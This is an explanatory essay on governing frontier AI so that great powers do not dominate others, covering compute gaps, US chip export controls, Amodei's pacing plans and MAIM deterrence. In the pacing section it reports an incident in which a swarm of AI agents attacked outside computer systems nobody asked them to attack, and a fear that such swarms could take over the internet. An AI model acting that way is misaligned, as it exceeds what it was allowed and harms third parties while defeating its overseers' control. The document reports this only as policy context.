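# Governing AI so that great powers do not use it to dominate others and its benefits are shared globally

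## Who holds the most capable AI, and what dominating others with it would mean

A handful of companies, almost all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A state that controls such systems might use them to force its will on other states, and the gains might stay with the people who already own the technology. Proposals for dealing with these risks range from bans on selling chips abroad to a new world agency. They rest on a few technical facts and on the political idea of domination, which commentators often leave undefined.

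### Frontier AI and the machines behind it

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single frontier model can write software, draft a contract and operate a web browser, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays.

Developers train such a model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. The trained model then needs the same kind of hardware each time someone uses it. *Compute* is the chips and processing power used for both, and training compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. More compute does not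 guarantee a better model. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored higher with perhaps an eighth of the training compute.

The hardware sits in warehouses that draw as much power as small cities, and the largest of these go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Most leading American AI companies keep their models' weights secret and sell access through servers they control, so they can turn a customer away or switch a model off. The developer of an *open-weight model* instead publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have released many of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on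 average. Even so, in a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

Two further terms refer to AI that may come later. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Writers define these terms differently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) applies "AGI" to systems that can automate most tasks people perform, and extends "superintelligence" to AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The plausibility of a forecast about how AGI will affect the balance of power can therefore depend on which definition is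 used.

### How far ahead the United States is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single scale. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the American lead at six to nine months.

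A Stanford report from April 2026 seems to point the other way, finding that little of the American advantage remains, according to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because a lag of some months can correspond to a modest difference in ability. The four-month lag of open-weight models, for instance, amounts to 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That gap may matter little to someone asking whether a Chinese model can do most of the same work, but it will matter to someone who expects AI to speed up its own improvement. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they don't show how far ahead a company's unreleased systems may be.

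The gap in compute is wider. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined. An earlier dataset, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave the United States about 75% and China 15%. It covered only known large machines, so the lower figure for China in the newer count does not necessarily mean that its share has fallen. Wang describes US capacity as roughly seven times China's, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one.

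*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. It calculates how much power the computers could use from the size and number of cooling units visible in satellite images, and infers the types of chip from Huawei's sales figures. The estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, together equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

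The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. But Horinger is large by Chinese standards, since a broad search by Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

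China is much shorter of advanced chips than of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of data centres of every kind at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and they are weaker, so *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that it will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute. American export controls, which limit sales of chips and chipmaking machines abroad, account for much of the shortfall.

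Companies own most of this hardware. Their share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, and in May 2025 the largest known public machine had less than a quarter of the performance of the largest private one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares the $53 billion that China's Alibaba plans to invest over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. In practice, a few firms hold the American lead, and the American government must persuade, pay or compel them if it wants to use it.

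The United States and China have produced the most AI models, while some regions have produced very few. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's digest of Stanford data, counts 1,618 models from the United States and 849 from China between 2018 and 2025. Europe and Central Asia together produced 666, South Asia 21, and Latin America and the Caribbean two.

### Domination, influence and market strength

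A large lead in AI becomes domination when it gives one party a standing ability to impose its will on another that cannot refuse or hold it to account, even if the ability is never used. This idea of domination comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, set it out in *Republicanism* (1997). On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to take into account the interests and opinions of those who suffer it. Pettit's stock example is the slave of a kindly master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still depends on his goodwill and has every reason to keep him happy.

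Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power to interfere that nobody will use reduces it very little. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether they are right. On their view, a well-meaning country with overwhelming AI might be tolerable. But if the power itself is what matters, the country's good intentions don't solve the problem, because its government could change and the countries it could dominate would have no say in that.

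Influence differs from domination in that the other side can refuse. A government that persuades its neighbours to copy its AI law, or offers them cheap chips in return for a trade deal, is influencing them rather than dominating them as long as they can bear the consequences of refusing. In practice, the difference is one of degree. The European Union's rules spread abroad because firms and governments find it convenient to follow them, yet Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that poorer countries are in effect compelled to conform to frameworks that overlook their priorities.

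Ordinary market strength is also not domination. Suppose a country's hospitals all run on one foreign company's model. The company can charge high prices but cannot dictate policy if the hospitals can switch to a rival within a few months and a court can enforce the contract. Without rivals and a court, the same sale gives the company power over the country.

By this definition, strong states have dominated weak ones in some respects since long before AI. The question for AI governance is how far AI would extend that power, and whether it would let strong states dominate states that can now refuse them. Pettit later applied his account to relations between peoples, and counted other states, private corporations and international agencies as possible dominators.

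### Three routes to it

The most discussed route to dominance is military superiority. Amadori and colleagues describe two steps. First, AI that can do most AI research would widen its owner's lead, since each improvement speeds up the next. The owner would then use that lead to build weapons and defences, which might include cyberattacks able to disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and large coordinated swarms of drones. The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. It is disputed whether any lead would grow that large, but a state could dominate weaker neighbours with a much smaller one.

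A country that controls access to AI can dominate others without using force. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, Fedasiuk (2026) calls the United States the world's supplier of advanced compute. The United States could cut off that supply. Okolo and Raji describe how poorer countries adopt systems that foreign firms designed for other conditions and come to depend on them. Once a country's tax offices, banks and power grids run on foreign AI, a threat to withdraw it may be enough to make that country comply. Open-weight models weaken this threat because no supplier can take back a downloaded copy, but they don't remove it, since running the copy still requires chips.

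The remaining route is to capture most of the economic gains. If AI does work that people now do for wages, income shifts towards whoever owns the models and the compute. Parrack notes that with nine times the compute, the United States could field about nine times as many AI workers as China, even with equally good models. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other work (8.5 units against China's 0.5). Rich countries can trade with poorer ones that remain free to refuse, but their wealth becomes domination when a poorer country has lost its own sources of income and lives on transfers that the richer one can stop at will.

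### What there is to share

*Benefit sharing* means deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social gains. These gains take several forms, and a country can receive one without the others. It may receive income through taxes, dividends or direct payments. Services, such as a medical adviser or a tutor on a phone, reach only people with an internet connection, and Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that 37% of people in Africa are online, compared with 67% worldwide. Know-how is harder to share because many universities in poorer countries lack the computing resources and specialised staff for advanced work, and trained researchers leave for better pay. Countries can also gain a say in how companies build AI and who may use it. Okolo and Raji observe that rich countries' frameworks, including the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly wealthy states), are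 gaining influence without the participation of most poorer countries.

That last item connects the two worries, because a country that gets free services and generous payments but has no way to object if they stop is in the same position as the kindly master's slave.

### Six positions and four questions

Six positions dominate the debate on what to do.

- The United States and its allies should stay ahead, a view that the AI company Anthropic puts as a demand that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".
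- Rivals can deter each other from seeking a monopoly, because each would sabotage another's bid for dominance, a condition its proponents call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).
- The United States and China should agree to limit AI, for instance through the cap on training compute that Finke (2026) examines in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.
- Several countries should build the most advanced AI together, so that none of them owns it alone.
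- Every country should have a say, through the United Nations or a new world body.
- Countries without frontier AI should build their own bargaining power, above all the *middle powers*, which have economic or diplomatic weight but do not build frontier AI themselves.

People who hold these views disagree partly about values, but much of their disagreement is about four questions of fact. Would a lead in AI let one country dominate the rest? If not, there is no such dominance to gain by staying ahead or to prevent by threatening sabotage. Would rival states keep an agreement, and could they check each other? A treaty needs *verification*, meaning ways for its parties to check that the others are complying. A joint project needs it too if its members promise to stop competing work at home. Would the countries and companies ahead share the benefits once they no longer needed anyone's help?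 And would shared control prevent concentrated power, or only move it from a government to whoever runs the shared institution?

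## The view that the United States and its allies should stay ahead

Supporters of an American-led advantage expect that someone will soon build AI powerful enough to coerce everyone else. They argue that it should be a group of democracies, whose leaders face elections, courts and a free press, rather than the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which faces none of these checks.

Parity with China would not reassure supporters of this view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) reproduces the main passage. He wrote that if China can obtain millions of advanced chips, both countries will have powerful AI, and China could then pull ahead by directing more talent, capital and attention to military uses. Without those chips, the United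 States and its allies would lead, at least for a while. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes him as saying that the aim is to stop China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

A lead may also make it easier to be careful. A developer that is well ahead can hold a model back for another month of testing with less risk of being overtaken than one in a close race. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he still worries about a race, particularly between equally matched countries, and that this worry does not conflict with his support for chip controls.

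### Winning first and sharing afterwards

Amodei had put forward a fuller plan, which he called an "entente strategy", in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use the resulting advantage to gain military superiority and, at the same time, to offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amadori and colleagues quote the result he hoped for, an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

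Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion through a harsher argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that AI systems would then take over AI research, compressing years of progress into months. A lead of a few months could then mean the difference between roughly human-level systems and far superior ones. He compared the military advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had better sensors and weapons and killed tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers while losing about 300 of its own. He expected the advantage from superintelligence to be larger, enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed state.

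Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to take charge of the effort and AI companies to guard their secrets far better, since a rival could erase the lead by stealing the model weights. He also valued a long lead because a country two years ahead could spend some months on safety at the critical moment, which a country only two months ahead could not do.

Both plans end in an offer to the losers, but the timing differs, which matters a great deal to everyone outside the coalition. Amodei would share benefits along the way to win countries over, so those countries would have something to bargain with. Aschenbrenner would wait until it was clear that the United States would win, then offer China and other adversaries a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for limits on their own AI. By then the United States would no longer need their consent, and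 they would have no way to enforce its promise.

Neither man treated victory as certain. Aschenbrenner warned that China had a clear path to "putting up a very serious fight". Amadori and colleagues note that people who hold this view tend to present a democratic lead as a goal rather than a prediction.

### American policy since 2025

The US government aims to stay ahead in AI but has not adopted the entente. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, contains more than 90 proposed federal actions. Many of them would remove regulations or speed up permits for data centres and power supply. Under the plan, American companies would export the full range of AI products, from chips to applications, to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, and the government would enforce chip controls more strictly, for example by checking where exported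 chips end up.

An executive order issued on the same day set up an export programme. Groups of companies propose complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the Commerce Department picks which ones the government will back with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The reasoning is that a country that builds its hospitals and ministries around one supplier's technology seldom switches. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, made the same point to a Senate committee, describing a competition over "global diffusion" alongside the one to build the best models and saying that the CCP was "doubling down" on it (Chhabra, 2025).

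Under the programme, countries do not have to be democratic or support democracy to join the American alliance. Amodei's proposed coalition consists of democracies and rewards countries for supporting democracy. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies. A supporter could reply that Gulf money and electricity strengthen the American side. But the argument that the leaders will be accountable to voters weakens as more of the hardware moves to countries without elections.

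### How the chip controls work

Restricting China's supply of chips is the longest-running part of the strategy. The first broad controls date from October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which opposes the controls, says they arose because officials shifted from worrying about anyone misusing AI to worrying about China in particular.

To apply the export controls, American regulators score each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China. Another test, based on performance per unit of chip area, covers smaller chips that a buyer might combine. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about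 2,400, to stay under these limits. The government later required licences for the H20 too, and then began to grant them.

The rules also apply outside the United States. A Taiwanese factory makes most of Nvidia's chips, but the United States claims authority over them because the factory uses American tools and software. Separate controls cover the machines that make chips and the high-speed memory that AI chips need. For these controls, the United States depends on its allies. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China.

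Chinese buyers' access then depends on how the Commerce Department treats licence applications. For years it refused them by default. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A rule in January 2026 put this into practice by allowing case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. The H200 falls within both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score too high, at about 36,000 and up. The rule also capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most powerful chip the US would allow China to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

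Chinese companies could still rent chips that they could not legally import, for example by using a data centre in Malaysia, because no chip crossed the Chinese border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this in mid-November 2026. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department.

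The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the clearest account of the rule's terms. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that buyers there might pass them on to China. It exempts shipments to qualifying American-owned customers if the supplier reports them. Morrison Foerster gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, three days after the government filed it, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

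### Whether the controls widened the gap

The controls have almost certainly widened the gap in compute. Chinese technology companies have the money to buy Nvidia's chips in bulk and did so while they could. Since then, China has had to rely largely on Huawei, which produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

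The controls' effect on Chinese models is much harder to see. CAISI's estimate of how far the models lagged in April 2026 was still close to the seven-month average since 2023. The lag should have kept growing if the controls were steadily holding Chinese developers back.

Supporters of export controls offer several explanations for how Chinese labs have built capable models despite them. Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* reports Amodei's argument that DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model startled investors in January 2025, had acquired tens of thousands of high-end chips before the restrictions tightened. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese labs make up for their lack of compute through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000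 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024 alone. Until November 2026, Chinese labs could also rent chips.

All of this is plausible, but it doesn't prove that tighter controls would have widened the gap. Distillation requires access to a model, not to restricted chips, so chip controls do little to prevent it. The controls may also have prevented Chinese developers from catching up altogether. Nobody can observe what Chinese labs would have built with unlimited chips. The evidence is consistent with the controls having slowed China's progress by some months, or having mostly reduced how many people and companies its models can serve.

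The controls may also do harm in the longer term. If Chinese firms can't count on American chips, they have a reason to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei the revenue and experience to improve. Few Chinese firms have bought licensed H200s. In the Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own range of chips, and guessed that the effort was "probably many years behind". If Bessent is right, the harm will come after the period that matters most to Amodei. Amodei argued in January 2026 that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for powerful AI would very likely fall within those years (SiliconANGLE 2026). Someone who expects AI to develop more slowly should worry more about the harm, because China might no longer need American chips by the time a lead became decisive.

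### Bessent's case for competing while talking

Bessent became the administration's main public advocate of keeping the American lead in AI in late 2026. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which he told an American audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the United States and China, and also promoted a new dialogue with China on AI risks. Ten days later, after returning from a summit in Shenzhen, he said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

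In his view, the talks and the competition do not interfere with each other, because both countries want to avoid accidents and misunderstandings, whichever is ahead. The two governments can warn each other of a serious incident without revealing how their best models work.

The two aims conflict when safety requires slowing down. In September, after agreeing with President Xi Jinping to set up the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government that accepts only safety measures that preserve its lead rules out the ones it would need if the technology were moving too fast to control. Amodei discussed this problem the same month.

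### How much of a lead can be spent on caution

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that he had come to believe companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

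Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees to check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

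Dario Amodei argued that if American companies slow down without China, the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects would run the same risk of losing control of their systems that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

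Suppose that American models are seven months ahead and that Chinese labs advance at a steady pace. American labs can then give up only seven months of progress in total before the Chinese labs catch up, however the American labs spread out the delay. If they slow to a fraction *r* of the Chinese pace, they lose 1 − *r* months of lead every month, so the lead lasts 7 ÷ (1 − *r*) months. That is 14 months at half the Chinese pace and 28 months at three-quarters.

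Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. A seven-month lead is too short to provide that time. The actual lead may be longer, because the best American systems are unreleased. Chinese labs that distill American models would also slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly. *America First*, a newsletter essay, describes the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model, and so raises the question of whether it could slow down alone. If it could not, the extra time would have to come from holding China back or from an agreement with it.

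Amodei pairs his call for caution with stricter controls because each month they add to the lead over China is a month that American developers could spend on testing. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei also asked for action against smuggling, remote access and unauthorised distillation, and for better security at AI companies. The 2024 plan used the lead to win, while the 2026 plan would also use it up to allow time for testing.

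In November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposed that American law require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If every American company did the same, a six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the seven-month lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that he backs three bills on chip controls, including the Chip Security Act, which would enable exporters to locate their chips.

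"Limited by the lead" is hard to apply to real decisions. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which lead Amodei means, since one country could have the best models while the other had more factories, robots and drones. Months of lag on benchmarks don't measure military strength. Someone must also decide when the lead is running out, and the companies that would make or inform that judgement would profit from ending the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate its own pace, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he wrote. Embedded evaluators would help with this conflict of interest if they answered to someone other than the companies.

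### Trusting a leader that others cannot hold to account

The main objection from people outside the coalition is that the strategy would leave them dependent on a power they cannot vote out, sue or refuse. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry has an obvious interest in saying so, but people outside government also object. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, says he wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone and writes, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that."

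A rival that expects to be at the leader's mercy also has little reason to cooperate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign an agreement to slow AI if it leaves China permanently in second place. Trying to keep the lead may therefore make the third step of Amodei's own plan harder to carry out.

Supporters of this view have a good reply to part of this. If someone is going to have overwhelming power, they say, the choice is between a leader with some internal checks and one with almost none, and criticizing the leader does not remove that choice. Amodei also accepts that democracies can abuse AI. In January 2026 he called for laws to protect civil liberties, great caution about autonomous weapons and surveillance, and "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone". Anthropic has argued with the Pentagon over what the military may do with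 its models, which is at least an attempt by a supplier to set terms for the government it is helping to strengthen.

The reply compares an American monopoly with a Chinese one, so it holds only if a rough balance of power is impossible. The checks that Amodei lists also protect citizens of the leading country much better than they protect anyone else. An American court can stop the government from spying on Americans, but it will not usually hear a Brazilian's complaint that the United States has cut off Brazil's supply of chips.

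The November 2026 rule is a small example of this. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand are not adversaries of the United States, but within days the rule made their companies' access to advanced chips depend on an American licence. American-owned data centres in the same countries can qualify for an exemption. Washington had a reason for the rule, since chips were probably leaking to China through some of these countries. But the power is still arbitrary in Pettit's terms, because Washington did not have to listen to those affected.

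Some members of the coalition have more bargaining power with the United States than others. The Dutch government can withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, and Taiwan and Japan also make chip industry products that the United States could not quickly replace, so Washington has to negotiate with these countries. Brazil has no comparable product to withhold and would have to rely on American goodwill.

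## The view that rivals can deter each other from seeking a monopoly

A rough balance of power might last if each side could wreck the other's attempt to upset it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that the United States and China are already in what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

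Suppose Washington began the kind of government-led sprint to superintelligence that Aschenbrenner recommended. If the project succeeded and the Americans kept control of the system, they might gain weapons that China could not resist. If they lost control of it, the system could threaten everyone, including China. Because both outcomes would put China's survival at risk, Chinese leaders would have reason to stop the project early, whatever Washington promised about peaceful use. American leaders who expected this would have less reason to start the sprint, and the same reasoning would discourage China from starting its own.

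This view is both a prediction about how states will behave and a recommendation that they make the resulting standoff safer. Someone can believe that states will sabotage each other and still think sabotage is a terrible way to manage AI. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates the prediction from the recommendation because critics and defenders had confused them.

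### From espionage to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses. A worried state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. It could then sabotage them covertly, for instance by tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs badly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical attacks on the data centres, and finally broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Each step gives the target a chance to stop before the next one.

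In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage is real because AI projects are easy to damage. They point out that frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, that most companies have weak security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

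An unmanaged standoff of this kind could easily turn into a war, so the proposal includes ways to stabilise it. Governments would tell each other what would provoke an attack and how far they would go. They would prepare cyberattacks so that they had options short of bombing, and put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves chatbot users, first by spying and later through inspections. They would avoid fortifying their own projects, since a rival could take that as preparation for a bid for dominance.

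Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to hold for some years, until states can replace it with something easier to verify. They expect the threat of sabotage to push governments to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

### Terrorists and ordinary competition

Threatening to destroy data centres does little to deter a terrorist group that has none. The second part of *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore covers how to keep dangerous AI away from such groups, especially systems that could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. Developers would protect model weights from theft and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, which built the attacks on Firefox, make this harder than it looked in March 2025.

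The third part is competitiveness. A country that gives up on monopoly still has to avoid falling behind, so Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more AI chips at home, in case a war over Taiwan cuts off its supply, and to adopt AI and drones in its armed forces. They share Amodei's interest in chip controls and American strength. Unlike supporters of the entente strategy, they oppose trying to turn that strength into lasting supremacy, because they expect any such attempt to provoke an attack.

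To compete hard without bidding for dominance, states need some way to tell the two apart. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is hard because AI progress is so general. A model that is better at programming, for example, will usually be better at AI research too. MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will respond to a rival's bid for dominance, but doubts that their threats would prevent one. For a threat to deter, the target must know which act will provoke a response. The state making the threat must be able to detect that act in time, have the means to stop it, and be willing to use them.

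### A red line that both sides can see

Hendrycks's main candidate for a red line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people.

MIRI objects that a state that waits for a recursion before acting is acting almost as late as it can. A rival could also approach the line in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. The line already looks unclear. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which is more than assistance but less than full autonomy. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as a warning sign, while an American official could just as reasonably say that nobody had crossed the line.

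Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would fire.

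These examples involve acts, such as causing a national blackout, that everyone would recognise once they happened. But a company can raise the share of its research that AI does from 60% to 80% without outsiders noticing. The threatened state would then be unsure where the line was and whether its rival believed the line had been crossed.

A line could instead limit something visible, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. MIRI prefers this approach and accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to drawing the line earlier if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as the line.

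### Detecting a breakout in time

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a "threat of sabotage" regime much like MAIM. They work at MIRI and also favour a halt, but they treat the regime's stability as an open question. It depends on what they call breakout time, the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. The regime is stable only if

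time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

If China needed four months to become sure of an American breakout and two more to disrupt it, a breakout that took five months would succeed.

Rivals can currently see a good deal of each other's AI development because frontier training uses many thousands of chips in large buildings. But the high end of Epoch AI's satellite-based estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus was almost four times the low end, and satellite photographs of a building don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Barnett and Scher warn that other countries might get no early warning if a dangerous advance needed only a little extra training on an existing model.

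Counting chips may also be a poor way to track a rival's progress in AI. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had relied on better algorithms. Arnold writes that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence and set off an unnecessary attack. They might also miss a new model design and do nothing. Because each government would know that the other could attack over a false alarm, each would have a reason to strike first.

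Researchers disagree about how much time there would be to stop a recursion. MIRI finds it plausible that one could move too fast for anyone to identify and stop it, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the step from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both views rest on forecasts.

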